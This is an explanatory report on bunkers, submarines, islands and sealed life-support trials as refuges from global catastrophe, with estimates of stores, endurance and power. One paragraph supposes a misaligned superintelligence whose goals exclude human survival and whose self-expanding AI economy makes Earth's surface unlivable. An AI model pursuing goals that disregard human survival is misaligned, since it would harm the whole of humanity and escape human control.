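# Survival prospects of bunkers, islands and other isolated human refuges

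## What counts as a refuge, and what must it do?

A refuge is a place, built or natural, where some people could survive a global catastrophe and help rebuild afterwards. Government bunkers, submarines on patrol, remote islands and polar research stations can all serve as refuges. Definitions of a "global catastrophe" vary. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, counts events that kill at least 10 million people on at least two continents, which would include the Second World War and the 1918 influenza pandemic. Humanity survived both without refuges. People who propose building refuges are concerned with much rarer events, so severe that humanity's survival would depend on a few hundred or a few thousand people.

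Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, uses the word more narrowly, for places designed as refuges. He treats submarines, government bunkers and isolated peoples as groups that already do part of the same job by accident. The geographers Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams use the word more broadly. Their case study, which the Society for Risk Analysis reported on in *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022), counted China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19. Both places protected people against a contagious disease, but closed borders would do little against soot that blocked out the sun. The broader sense is still useful, because whether a place keeps its people alive depends on its food, its air and its distance from the danger, and hardly at all on why somebody built it.

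### Mass death, collapse and extinction

People who discuss "surviving" a catastrophe often conflate three outcomes. In a mass death, a large share of humanity dies, but the survivors' institutions and industries keep working or soon recover. In a collapse of civilisation, the survivors also lose the power grids, trade and governments that kept them fed, and many more die as a result. In an extinction, everyone dies, or so few people survive that the population later dies out.

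In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson bases his case for refuges on a distinction between the people a disaster kills directly and those who die in the collapse that follows. A modern economy needs a steady supply of electricity, water, food, transport and medicine, and a long failure of any one of these can bring down the rest. Cooperation also weakens, because people behave well partly to protect their future reputation, and in a severe crisis the future counts for less. Hanson's example is a judge who would normally refuse a bribe but takes one when his life is at stake. In his illustrative model of a near-extinction event, only one in fifty of the people who survive the initial disruption also survive the collapse, though he calls this split between the two kinds of death speculative.

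Humanity might recover even from such a deep collapse. Hanson assumed, as a reference point, that a hundred people living close together could start again as hunter-gatherers, and he estimated that their descendants might regain today's population and productivity within twenty thousand years. Researchers disagree about how many people it would take. But people would pay for a refuge because even a very slow recovery is much better than none. Beckstead notes that the expected cost per life saved is unimpressive. Someone who gives great weight to future generations will judge that cost differently, since the few people inside might be the ancestors of everyone who comes later.

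Could a refuge actually shift the odds? On Hanson's account that depends on how much people differ in their ability to withstand a disaster. Suppose they hardly differ. Then a disaster slightly stronger than one that kills most people kills everybody, there is almost no chance of landing near the borderline, and planning for a handful of survivors is pointless. Extending the statistics of war deaths on this assumption, Hanson arrived at a chance of roughly one in a thousand per year of an event that destroys humanity. Now suppose that distance, stored wealth, health and military strength make a large difference. For this case he used the formula

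$1/D = 1/S + 1/T$

where $T$ is the world's population, $D$ is the number of deaths, and $S$ is the severity of the event, in effect the toll that the record of smaller wars would predict if the population had no limit. A disaster whose severity equals the whole population then kills half of it, and one nine times as severe still leaves a tenth alive. The yearly chance of an event that kills everyone drops below one in three million, and the chance of one that leaves fewer than a hundred people is about one in five hundred thousand.

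No war has ever killed most of humanity, so both curves are guesses about how to extend the record, and these numbers are not forecasts. They show how much the results depend on variation between people. A refuge deliberately adds variation by making a small group far harder to kill than everyone else.

### The proposal for a standing crew

During the Cold War, many governments built shelters for officials and key military staff, and Switzerland and other countries built them for the public as well. Their builders wanted to help people survive the blast and the first fallout, or to keep a government running. Jebari points out that nobody meant these shelters to ensure the survival of the species.

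Hanson suggested adapting such shelters to other disasters, or building new ones. He imagined well-stocked secret rooms deep in a mine, with some way to watch the surface and block the entrance. Jason Matheny took up the idea the same year in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007). In a passage Beckstead quotes, Matheny suggested that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than refuges in space, and wrote that he knew of no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge built to protect humanity from a range of extinction events.

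Matheny credited Hanson with the idea of a refuge permanently occupied by as few as a hundred people. Jebari read Hanson as proposing shelters without a permanent crew, and objected to that. Hanson's August 2007 text allows both readings. He suggests rotating people through the refuge from a protected region where they practise a simple way of life. This implies that somebody is usually inside, but he never requires constant occupation.

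Jebari requires a refuge to be occupied at all times, because of disease. An engineered microbe could be highly lethal, spread through the air and take a long time to cause symptoms. By the time anyone recognised the catastrophe, some of the people fleeing to the shelter would already be infected. Only a group that was inside before the outbreak and could keep others out would be safe. He therefore proposes underground refuges with a crew of about 150, mostly aged 18 to 40. The state would draft them much as it drafts jurors and replace them every year or so, and replacements would first spend at least a few weeks in quarantine. The figure of 150 comes from an anthropologist's estimate of how many stable relationships one person can maintain (the range is 100 to 230), so it has more to do with keeping peace within the group than with genetics.

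Jebari's cost estimate is looser. He scales up an optimistic budget for a four-person lunar base and gets about 700 billion dollars for a Moon colony of 80, plus 150 billion a year to run it. For the underground refuge, he starts with the price of an Ohio-class submarine, 2 billion dollars with a crew of 155, and argues that even at ten times that price the refuge would be far cheaper than the Moon colony. He is probably right about that, but the submarine is a weaker guide to the refuge's actual cost, because submarines restock their food after each patrol and Jebari wants the refuge to hold provisions for decades.

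### Design qualities and surface independence

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) gives the fullest list of what a refuge needs. Isolation keeps the catastrophe and its aftermath away from the occupants, and self-sufficiency lets them stay isolated. The refuge should be occupied at all times, because a catastrophe may come without warning, and should hold enough people to found a new population. Secrecy would protect it from desperate outsiders, and monitoring the outside world would help the occupants judge when to leave. Seeds, tools and libraries would help them afterwards. The refuge should also be easy to reach and pleasant enough that people agree to live there and can bear to stay.

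Several of these qualities conflict. A secret site far from any city is hard for latecomers to reach. Locking the door against strangers also confines people whose families are on the surface, and Jebari worries that some of them would open it too early. He suggests a temporary lock that closes on a signal, such as a dramatic fall in the world's stock markets, or a rule that the door opens only by majority vote. He concedes that too little is known about how people behave in such a situation to be confident in either.

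Baum and colleagues' "gold standard" for a refuge is surface independence, the ability to function without taking anything from the Earth's surface, including air, water, food and cooling. They think such a refuge could be underground, under water or in space. In practice, refuges will meet the standard to varying degrees. For example, Baum and colleagues consider releasing an underground refuge's excess heat at the surface, which would make it less independent. Natural refuges fall further short. Turchin and Green (2018), in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, concede that an island meets the standard only partly, because ships and aircraft can reach it. But they think a very remote island with underground or underwater shelters might, in certain catastrophes, protect people better than a surface-independent bunker on the mainland.

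### The endurance condition

A refuge succeeds only if it can keep its occupants alive until the outside is livable, and if enough people with the right skills emerge. Its endurance is how long it can support them without outside supplies, which depends on what runs out first, whether that is food, reactor fuel, air filters or spare pumps. The outside is livable only if the air is breathable and people who emerge with empty stores can find enough food to last until their first harvest.

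Hanson and Jebari disagree about which skills and equipment survivors would need. Hanson would put real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers in a refuge. He argues that tools and knowledge are of little use without the society around them, so a hundred people could not keep modern machines working for long. Jebari would send people out with solar cells, hydroponic equipment, small factories and manuals, because earlier generations have used up the easily reached coal and oil that a second industrial revolution would need. They disagree partly because their aims differ. Hanson cares first that humanity continues, and thinks it matters little whether recovery takes one thousand years or a hundred thousand. Jebari wants to shorten the period in which survivors are few and exposed. Hanson's farmers look like the safer choice for the first winter outside, though a refuge could take some solar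 cells too.

Suppose a shelter holds 150 people and enough food to last them two years. If the hazard outside lasts one year, they come out with a year's food left, enough to feed them while they plant and harvest, even if the first crop is poor.

If the hazard lasts ten years, the same shelter runs out of food eight years too soon. Its 300 person-years of food could feed 30 people for the decade, but supporting so few people would meet the first half of the condition by putting the second half at risk. The occupants could instead grow part of their food. If they produce a fraction $f$ of what they eat, the store lasts $2/(1-f)$ years, so growing four fifths of their food would make the two-year store last ten years.

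If the hazard never ends, no store is large enough. The formula gives an unlimited time only when $f$ equals 1, and the occupants would also have to meet that condition for air, water, energy and every part that wears out. If they managed this, they might survive for generations, but humanity would be confined to the refuge, with nobody emerging to rebuild.

The mismatch between stores and hazards turns up in the literature too. A cobalt bomb is a hypothetical nuclear weapon with a casing that turns into cobalt-60, which has a half-life of 5.26 years. Jebari puts the period of lethal contamination at about 60 years. Beckstead says perhaps decades, and observes that government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year of food. Jebari's own design has trouble here: the small reactor that he offers as an example runs for 30 years without refuelling, half the time that his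 cobalt scenario demands. (The scenario itself is doubtful. Beckstead found no public record that anyone has built such a bomb, and an analysis from 1950 judged it unlikely that the fallout would spread evenly enough to kill everybody.)

Sixty years is a long time, but it is finite, so a planner can in principle provide for it. Such a catastrophe is bounded, meaning that its lethal conditions fade and survivors can eventually come out. The standard example is a nuclear winter, in which soot would block sunlight for years and then clear. A permanent transformation is an environmental change that continues to worsen or does not reverse on any timescale useful to survivors. Beckstead sorted the proposed catastrophes by whether refuges would help, and thought refuges would be of little use against very long-term environmental damage.

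People disagree about which of these categories fits a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans whose goals do not include human survival. Beckstead set "runaway AI" aside as a hostile force that would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. But such an AI could also endanger a refuge without hunting for anyone. It might build an AI economy, in which AI-run mines, factories, power plants and computers build more of themselves without human workers. If that economy kept growing, its heat and its demand for land and materials could make the surface unlivable as a side effect. People also disagree about whether the growth would level off, whether it would leave any places fit for people, and when, if ever, the occupants of a refuge could come out.

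## How long can bunkers and submarines run on what they store?

Most existing shelters with known supplies can sustain their occupants for a few days to a few months. Swiss civil shelters hold by far the most people. Their figures in the table come from the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters* (2023) and its web page *Shelters for the population*. The figures for government and private bunkers, gathered by Beckstead, are more than ten years old. The submarine figures come from navies, researchers and press reports on recent patrols.

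| Shelter | People | Endurance | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss civil shelters | About 9 million places in 370,000 shelters | Plans assume hours to a few days; weeks are technically possible | 2023 and later |
| US government bunkers | Not public | Not public | About 2014 |
| Radius Engineering private shelters | 8 to 200 adults in each | 6 months to 5 years (seller's claim) | About 2010 |
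| Vivos private shelters | 6,000 places planned | 1 year of food (seller's claim) | 2012 |
| US Ohio-class submarines | 155 in each | 77 days at sea on average; longest patrol 140 days | Crew 2017; patrols undated |
| British Vanguard-class submarines | About 140 in each | Built for 3 to 4 months; longest patrol about 217 days | November 2026 |

### Shelters on land

Switzerland has required builders to provide shelters since the 1960s, so that every resident would have a place near home in a war. The country has more shelter places than residents, but they are unevenly spread. Swissinfo's *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running* puts coverage at 107 per cent in the canton of Bern and 76 per cent in Geneva.

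A typical shelter is a concrete basement with a blast door. A ventilator draws in outside air, and the occupants can turn it by hand if the power fails. A filter can remove radioactive, biological and chemical contamination, and the air pressure inside stays slightly higher than outside to keep unfiltered air from leaking in. Each occupant has at least one square metre of floor and 2.5 cubic metres of space. This space holds about 0.7 kg of oxygen, slightly less than a person uses in a day. Without outside air, the carbon dioxide the occupants breathe out would harm them within hours.

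The shelters are even less well supplied with food than with air. The law requires owners to provide bunk beds and dry toilets, and the occupants bring their own supplies. The Federal Office for Civil Protection passes on the official advice to keep a week's food and nine litres of water per person. At three litres a day, the water would last three days, although large shelters may have their own supply. Beckstead cited an older claim that the communal bunkers held four and a half months of food and fuel, but it is not a reliable guide to what they hold today. Swissinfo gives 14 days as the usual design limit, based on how quickly radioactivity in the air declines after a nuclear explosion. The shelters are well suited to protecting people from fallout, but in a nuclear winter lasting several years, the occupants would then have to find food outside in the cold.

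Shelter equipment also ages. In *Änderung der Zivilschutzverordnung (Schutzbauten)* (2025), the Swiss defence ministry (VBS) says it wants owners to replace ventilators and filters after forty years, because an inspector cannot tell whether a sealed filter still works by looking at it, or whether a ventilator does from a short test run. Many public shelters still lack beds and toilets. The federal government will keep about 200 command posts and civil protection bases that are at least forty years old. Renewing them would cost 220 million francs and take 24 years at the current budget of about 9 million a year.

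Beckstead lists nine countries that have bunkers for their leaders, including the United States, Russia and Britain. The best-known American sites are Cheyenne Mountain, Mount Weather and Raven Rock. Their stocks and capacities are secret, and some sites may be unknown. For example, the US government hid a bunker for Congress under a West Virginia hotel until a journalist exposed it. Officials might have too little time to reach a bunker after a missile warning. Mount Weather was at first all-male, so its occupants could not have founded a new population.

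Most public figures on private shelters come from the companies that sell them. Radius Engineering, an American builder, said around 2010 that it had built 1,100 shelters to which about 10,000 people had access. It described them as totally self-contained, with a range of six months to five years. Vivos, which sells places in large shared shelters, reported 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places in 2012. It had completed one site in Indiana, and it promised a year of food and a store of frozen sperm and eggs. These sellers' claims are weak evidence of what the shelters stock now, and even weaker evidence of what they will stock in ten years.

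### Stores for one hundred people

To roughly check a claim that stores will last five years, we need only the daily amounts of food, oxygen and drinking water per person. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017), a paper on submarines, gives a minimum daily ration of 600 grams of dry rice, which provides about 2,100 kilocalories. Reasonable round assumptions for oxygen and drinking water are 0.8 kg and 3 kg per person per day, though both rise with heat and hard work.

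| Item | Per person per day | 100 people, one year | 100 people, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry food | 0.6 kg | 22 tonnes | 219 tonnes |
| Oxygen | 0.8 kg | 29 tonnes | 292 tonnes |
| Drinking water | 3 kg | 110 tonnes | 1,095 tonnes |
| Total | 4.4 kg | 161 tonnes | 1,606 tonnes |

Water makes up about two thirds of the weight, so it sets the limit if the shelter can hold only a certain tonnage. But it is also the easiest item to store. Ten years' supply would fit in a tank ten metres long, ten metres wide and eleven metres deep. (Washing would take much more.)

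Oxygen weighs less but is much harder to store. A 50-litre steel cylinder at 200 atmospheres holds about 13 kg, so 100 people would empty about 2,200 cylinders a year. They would also need to remove carbon dioxide. Lithium hydroxide, a common absorbent, takes up slightly less than its own weight of the gas, so each person would use about a kilogram a day, or 37 tonnes a year for the group. A shelter with plenty of electricity could make oxygen by splitting stored water instead of keeping cylinders, using about 0.9 kg of water per person per day. But a diesel generator would not help in a sealed shelter, because it also consumes oxygen.

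Most bunkers avoid these problems by drawing filtered air from outside and water from a well, so food runs out first. A ten-year stock of 219 tonnes of rice is large but feasible for a government or a rich buyer, although people could not live well on rice alone. Turchin and Green cite NASA rations of 1.7 kg per person a day, which would bring the ten-year total to about 620 tonnes.

The upper end of Radius's range is 200 adults for five years, or 1,000 person-years, the same as 100 people for ten years. If the shelter has outside air and a well, the claim is believable as long as someone has actually bought the food. Without outside air and a well, the shelter would need about 1,600 tonnes of stores, plus the absorbent, so a buyer should first find out where the air and water come from. Regenerating air, water or food inside the shelter would reduce these weights, but would require machinery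 that can break down.

### What submarine patrols show

A nuclear submarine's reactor powers the equipment that makes fresh water from the sea and oxygen from water, so food usually limits how long the crew can stay out. Ohio-class submarines average 77 days at sea followed by 35 days in port, according to the U.S. Navy's *SUBPAC Commands*. The longest patrol the U.S. Department of War lists for one of its missile submarines lasted 140 days.

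British crews have recently stayed out much longer. The Vanguard class, which carries Britain's nuclear missiles, stores food for about three to four months. One of these boats returned in March 2025 after 204 days, according to Navy Leaders' *Royal Navy Nuclear Sub Sets 204-Day Patrol Record* (2025), and Forces News' *Record-breakers* reported a 205-day patrol a year later. In November 2026 HMS Vengeance came back after about 217 days. Fakti.bg's *British Submarine Carrying Trident Missiles Sets Record* explains that analysts estimated this figure from the dates on which observers saw the boat leave and return, and that the defence ministry has not confirmed it.

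The crews managed this by carrying more food than the designers had planned for. Popular Science's *Nuclear submarine returns from record-breaking 217 days underwater* describes sailors on these long patrols stacking provisions in corridors and any other free space. Food can still run short. The EurAsian Times' *'Serious Loss Of Life' Feared By Medics* repeats a Sun report that a planned resupply failed during a six-month patrol, that the crew had to limit their calories, and that medics feared fatal accidents from exhaustion. This second-hand account is consistent with the size of the food stores.

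Long patrols also wear out the boat. *This Is What Submarine HMS Vengeance Looks Like* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) describes a hull covered in marine growth, with dripping rust and missing sound-absorbing tiles. Vengeance had stayed out at least a week longer than planned because the boat due to relieve her turned back with a fault. Repairs can take far longer than patrols, and after a global catastrophe there might be no dockyard to do them. HMS Vanguard's last refit took almost seven years, according to Ali Kefford in the Spectator.

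The length of a record patrol also overstates how long a crew's supplies would last after a disaster, because the crew may already have used some of them. If a boat leaves with 90 days of food and the catastrophe comes on day 70, the crew has 20 days of full rations left. To be a dependable refuge, a submarine would need a large reserve that the crew did not touch on ordinary patrols.

### Converting a submarine into a refuge

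Turchin and Green proposed doing roughly this. They argue that submarines are hard to find, can move away from danger, sit in water that cools their reactors and would be difficult for desperate survivors to break into. Their cheapest option is to leave the boats on military duty but add more women to the crews and carry seeds, books and tools for rebuilding. A more ambitious option is to remove the weapons from a retired submarine and fill the space with supplies. They would paint it yellow, give it an international crew and perhaps sail it under the United Nations flag, so that no navy mistook it for a threat.

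| Stage in Turchin and Green's plan | People | Time without the surface | Cost in US dollars | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military submarines as they are | About 1,000 | 3–4 months | None | Now |
| Refuge supplies on military submarines | About 1,000 | 4 months | 1–100 million | 2020 |
| One old submarine rebuilt | 100–300 | 6 months | About 1 billion | 2025 |
| One new purpose-built submarine | 200–500 | 2 years or more | 2 billion | 2030 |
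| One very large "ark" | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | 20 billion | 2040 |
| Fleet of about ten | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | 100 billion | 2040 |
| The same fleet with a port island for each boat | 2,000–5,000 | 50 years | 200 billion | 2040–2050 |

They add a last stage, some time after 2050, in which robots and frozen embryos might last for hundreds of years.

Turchin and Green call these costs and dates preliminary, and some of the costs look too low. They price a new refuge submarine at $2 billion and a new American Columbia-class missile submarine at $6 billion, even though the refuge would also have a titanium hull, a second reactor and equipment for growing food. They price the ark at $20 billion in the table and as much as $100 billion in the text. The estimates for the early stages deserve more trust, because those stages mostly add cargo and training to existing submarines.

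Their figures for endurance contain a larger puzzle. In the text, Turchin and Green write that an Ohio-class boat could carry supplies for five years, but in the table they give the rebuilt boat six months. The five years come from a calculation of weight. An Ohio-class submarine can carry 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each, so removing them frees 1,416 tonnes. Turchin and Green allow 5 kg per person per day for food, medicine, clothing and spare parts, and divide:

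$$\frac{24 \times 59{,}000\ \text{kg}}{155\ \text{people} \times 5\ \text{kg per day}} \approx 1{,}827\ \text{days}$$

That is almost exactly five years. The ration is generous, since the same weight of rice would last the crew more than 41 years at 0.6 kg per person a day. But the supplies also have to fit. A Trident II missile is about 13.4 metres long and 2.1 metres across, so 24 of them take up roughly 1,100 cubic metres. Fitting 1,416 tonnes into that space would require cargo denser than water. At the density of dry rice, about 0.8 tonnes per cubic metre, the space would hold about 900 tonnes, or a little over three years of supplies at 5 kg per person a day.

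Turchin and Green don't explain why their table gives six months when their calculation gives five years. A larger crew does not explain the difference, since the full weight of supplies would still last 300 people about two and a half years. The most likely explanation is that the table estimates how long the whole system would work, while the calculation covers only what the submarine could carry. Elsewhere in the paper, they discuss several things that could fail before the food ran out: the chemicals that absorb carbon dioxide, equipment that only a dockyard can repair, and the hull, which gathers marine growth and corrodes.

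HMS Vengeance's crew stayed out for about seven months while the boat was still on military duty, which suggests that six months is too low an estimate for a submarine carrying extra food. Five years would be more than eight times as long as that patrol, and no crew has come close to it.

### Reactors, repairs and crews

The reactor is unlikely to be the weakest part of a boat in good condition. Turchin and Green say an Ohio-class reactor can run for 15 to 20 years between refuellings, though they note that its real performance is secret, and that the reactor in its Columbia-class successor can run for 40 to 50 years. The navy refuels Ohio-class submarines midway through their service lives, so a retired boat may have used most of its second load of fuel. Refuelling it would add to the cost of the conversion.

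The need for maintenance would probably end a long stay sooner. The U.S. Navy expects 15 or more years between major overhauls, but only with 35 days of work in port after a typical patrol. In five years at sea, a boat would miss about sixteen of those visits. Turchin and Green think five years is the longest a submarine could last without an overhaul in port. They suggest keeping it almost still in deep water near its base to reduce wear on the engines, and stocking it with plenty of spare parts and a metal 3-D printer. They point out that in most catastrophes the crew could spend much of the time on the surface. That would make repairs easier, but it would leave the boat less protected from the hazard it had submerged to avoid.

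Turchin and Green count 130 to 150 active nuclear submarines worldwide and guess that 35 to 70 are at sea at any time, but their table has only 10. Submarine movements are secret, so nobody outside the navies can confirm the number, but the American missile fleet allows a rough check. According to the U.S. Navy's *Submarine Force Facts*, it has 14 ballistic-missile submarines. If all of them kept to the average cycle of 77 days at sea and 35 in port, nine or ten would be at sea, with about 1,500 people aboard. Long overhauls reduce that number, while attack submarines and other navies' boats add to it, so 10 looks like a cautious figure for the whole world.

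Turchin and Green estimate, without showing a calculation, that refuge submarines would have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of securing human survival, depending on the catastrophe. They consider the people aboard one of the weakest parts of the plan. Navies have long experience of choosing and training crews for months of confinement, and Turchin and Green are somewhat reassured that no mass breakdown is known. But those crews expected to go home, and British submariners on patrol can receive a 120-word message from their families each week, though naval officials may remove bad news first. After a catastrophe, the crew would know that most of their relatives were probably dead, and they would not know when they could come ashore. Recruiting people before a catastrophe is another problem. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post announcing *Aquatic Refuges for Surviving a Global Catastrophe*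 doubted that many people would want to live in a submarine as a precaution. The reply suggested offering pay and prestige, or making a year aboard a condition for going to Mars.

Today's crews would also make a poor founding population because so few of them are women. The US Navy opened submarine service to women in 2010 and had selected 50 for the Ohio class by 2016. Each boat has two crews that take turns at sea, so Turchin and Green estimated that only a few women would be aboard any one of them. The share has probably risen since then. Popular Science puts women at roughly a tenth of the Royal Navy, which would mean 14 women in a submarine crew of 140 if the share were the same there. The magazine also reports that the Royal Navy dismissed, demoted or disciplined dozens of servicemen after women in the submarine service described sexual bullying. Turchin and Green want crews to be half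 women, and they estimate that this change and survival training could turn the boats already at sea into 20 to 60 refuges. This would cost far less than a new submarine, but navies would first have to persuade many more women to join and stay.

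## Can a sealed refuge make its own food, air and spare parts?

A refuge can outlast its stores only by reusing its occupants' waste. A closed life support system uses energy to turn that waste back into air, water and food. In trials, small crews have lived on recycled air and water for about a year. No crew has produced all of its own food in a long trial, and none has tried to make its own pumps, lamps or medicines.

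### From waste back to air, water and food

The most urgent task in a sealed room is to remove carbon dioxide. A fan can blow the air through a mineral that traps the gas and releases it when heated. The mineral can be reused thousands of times, unlike the lithium hydroxide a shelter might store.

Electricity can split water into hydrogen and oxygen. On the International Space Station, a reactor can combine the hydrogen with captured carbon dioxide to get some of the water back:

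$$\mathrm{CO_2 + 4H_2 \rightarrow CH_4 + 2H_2O}$$

But the methane (CH₄) carries hydrogen away. Splitting water yields two molecules of hydrogen for each molecule of oxygen. A person who breathes that oxygen gives off nearly one molecule of carbon dioxide, and converting that takes four molecules of hydrogen. The hydrogen is enough for only about half of the carbon dioxide, so the station vents the rest and needs water deliveries to replace what it loses.

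Other machines on the station condense the moisture from breath and sweat and distil the crew's urine. NASA announced in 2023 that this equipment had recovered 98 per cent of the water. A refuge could replace the lost 2 per cent from a modest storage tank. If 100 people each used 11 kg of water a day for drinking and washing, they would lose about 80 tonnes in ten years.

Food is much harder. As Porterfield, Tulodziecki and colleagues (2025), in *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics*, point out, American space life support relies on deliveries of food, some water and other supplies. A refuge without deliveries could use plants, which build sugars and starches (roughly CH₂O) out of carbon dioxide and water:

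$$\mathrm{CO_2 + H_2O \rightarrow CH_2O + O_2}$$

People reverse this reaction when they digest the food, so a refuge that regrew everything its occupants ate would also regenerate nearly all of their oxygen.

Inedible straw, leaves and roots complicate the balance of oxygen and carbon dioxide, and may make up half or more of a crop, according to Gitelson and Lisovsky (2008), in *Creation of Closed Ecological Life Support Systems*. While these parts grow, they release oxygen that the crew doesn't need yet. When they burn or rot, they use up that oxygen and return carbon and minerals for the next crop. Carbon dioxide rises sharply if the crew burns too much straw at once, and the plants run short of carbon if the straw piles up.

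Human waste also contains nitrogen, which crops need. *Development of Nitrogen Recycling Strategies for Bioregenerative Life Support Systems in Space* describes a Japanese facility that burned faeces, urine and crop waste to recover carbon dioxide. Burning is quick and kills germs, but it turns much of the nitrogen into a gas that most plants cannot use.

### Trials with crews sealed inside

The best evidence comes from three facilities where crews lived for months on air renewed by plants. In the table, "closure" means the share of the crew's daily needs, by weight, that the system regenerated.

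| Trial | Crew | Length | Food grown inside | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, Siberia, three trials, 1972–84 | 2 or 3 | 4 to 6 months each | Disputed: about half, or 93% | About 95% |
| Biosphere 2, Arizona, 1991–93 | 8 | 2 years | About 80% | No comparable figure |
| Lunar Palace 1, Beijing, 2014 | 3 | 105 days | 55% by dry weight | 97% |
| Lunar Palace 1, Beijing, 2017–18 | 4 at a time | 370 days | 73% by dry weight | 98.2% |

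Soviet scientists built BIOS-3 underground in Krasnoyarsk to develop life support for bases on the Moon or Mars. *Bios-3* (Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky, 1997) describes a welded steel box 14 metres long and 9 metres wide, divided into four rooms. The crew lived in one room, and in the final layout the other three held 63 square metres of wheat, vegetables and chufa, a sedge with oily tubers. The crews also received freeze-dried meat through an airlock every month, as the scientists hardly considered a vegetarian crew, since "Siberians must have their meat!" On this diet, the crews stayed healthy and kept their weight within a kilogram of where it had started.

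Without recycling, each person in BIOS-3 would have needed about 13.1 kg of food, oxygen, water and other consumables a day. Recycling cut this to 0.6 kg, or 4.6 per cent, mainly because water and oxygen made up more than nine tenths of the original weight. What remained was mostly food and nutrients for the plants. A refuge with the same recycling could do without outside air and water, but 100 people would still need 218 tonnes of supplies over ten years, about the weight of rice they would need in a bunker with outside air and a well.

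It is unclear how much of its crew's food BIOS-3 grew. Gitelson and Lisovsky, two of the project's leaders, put the share at 93 per cent, but the harvests they list come to 681 grams of dry edible crops a day for a crew of two or three, little more than one person's minimum ration. One set of design figures in the earlier paper gives 95 per cent closure for a system that grows half of its crew's food. That share fits the harvests better.

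Small imbalances also built up inside the box. During the second trial, nickel, aluminium, chromium and lead in the plants and their nutrient solution rose to 10 to 20 times their starting levels. The metals came from solder, new steel and filters. They did no visible harm, and the scientists prevented the build-up in the third trial by changing the materials. Other substances left the cycle for good, mainly in ash and dried faeces, and the system kept only about a fifth of its minerals. Salisbury and colleagues call these "deadlock substances" and conclude that no such system can be completely closed. People could recover many of the minerals from the ash if they had a source of acid to extract them.

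Biosphere 2 was a much larger experiment, a sealed glasshouse of 1.27 hectares with a farm, a rainforest, a desert and a small ocean. Its designers wanted it to supply all the crew's food, according to Allen and Nelson (1999). Eight people entered in September 1991 and stayed for two years. Electricity, heating and cooling came from an energy centre outside.

Over the first 475 days, the oxygen in the air fell from 20.9 to 14.4 per cent. Dempster (2008), in *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties*, explains that soil microbes and other organisms used oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. Much of the carbon dioxide they gave off reacted with bare concrete rather than building up in the air, and the calcium carbonate this formed locked the oxygen away. The crew suffered headaches and fatigue. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* recounts that the managers pumped in oxygen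 after the crew's doctor could no longer do a simple calculation.

This slow decline was detectable only because the building was so airtight, exchanging less than 10 per cent of its air with the outside each year. Dempster calculated that a leak of 1 per cent a day would have hidden the loss. A leaky bunker could therefore pass a long test while its occupants unknowingly depended on outside air leaking in. BIOS-3 was about as airtight as Biosphere 2, so its results do not have this weakness.

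The crew of Biosphere 2 also went hungry. *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2* (Silverstone and Nelson, 1996) reports that their 2,000-square-metre farm met about 80 per cent of their nutritional needs. *The calorically restricted low-fat nutrient-dense diet in Biosphere 2* (Walford, Harris and Gunion, 1992) records that they averaged only 1,780 kilocalories a day early in their stay. They each lost around 10 kg at first. Their blood pressure and cholesterol also fell, but people rebuilding a society by hand would need more food.

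Lunar Palace 1 at Beihang University has the best results so far. During its 370-day trial, crews grew 35 kinds of plants on 120 square metres and raised mealworms on crop waste for protein. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* that the system recycled all the oxygen and water the crew used, but broke down only 67 per cent of the solid waste. The water passed through reactors that combined membranes, activated carbon and microbes. The plants met all the crew's needs for plant-based food, but the crew also ate food from outside. Two groups of four took turns, and the longest single stay was 200 days.

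The researchers also deliberately cut the power for two, three and four hours. In the dark the plants stopped absorbing carbon dioxide, and its concentration rose by 250 to 310 parts per million an hour. It settled within a day of the lights coming back on. If it had kept rising at that rate, it would have taken 30 to 40 hours to pass 1 per cent, the highest level that Salisbury and colleagues consider suitable for a living space. A refuge that relies on plants for its air would therefore need backup power or a chemical absorbent.

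A sealed refuge would also need a generous margin of crop area to allow for crop failures and for the occupants who exhale the most carbon dioxide. In the 105-day trial, 69 square metres of plants could absorb all the carbon dioxide from one man and two women, but not from three men, according to *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*.

### The power needed to grow food

A person who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day takes in about 120 watts of chemical energy:

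$$\frac{2{,}500 \times 4{,}184\ \text{J}}{86{,}400\ \text{s}} \approx 121\ \text{W}$$

Growing crops under lamps wastes most of the electricity used. If LED lamps turn half of their electricity into light that plants can use, the crop stores 5 per cent of this light as biomass, and people can eat half of the biomass, the overall efficiency is $0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.5$, or 1.25 per cent. At that efficiency, growing one person's food takes nearly 10 kilowatts of continuous power. The lamps would need 12 kilowatts per person at 1 per cent efficiency and 6 kilowatts at 2 per cent.

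BIOS-3 used far more. Its old xenon lamps pushed the facility's demand to about 400 kilowatts, or more than 130 for each member of a crew of three. A hydroelectric plant supplied the power, and water from the same river carried away the heat. For a system that grew all of its crew's food, Salisbury and colleagues give 8.5 kilowatts of usable light and 56 square metres of plants per person. With lamps that are half efficient, that would take 17 kilowatts of electricity. The estimate is above the range of 6 to 12 kilowatts, apparently because it allows for animal products. Gitelson and Lisovsky calculate that producing just 50 grams of animal protein a day doubles the amount of plant matter a system must grow. (Mealworms are a cheaper choice because they can eat old leaves and fermented straw.)

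At 10 kilowatts per person, lamps to grow food for 100 people would need a constant megawatt, and the refuge would have to get rid of nearly all of it as heat. Stored fuel is not a sensible way to supply this much power, because a diesel generator would burn almost 2,000 tonnes a year to grow food that 22 tonnes of rice could replace. Lamps make sense only with a power source such as a nuclear reactor, a river or hot underground rock.

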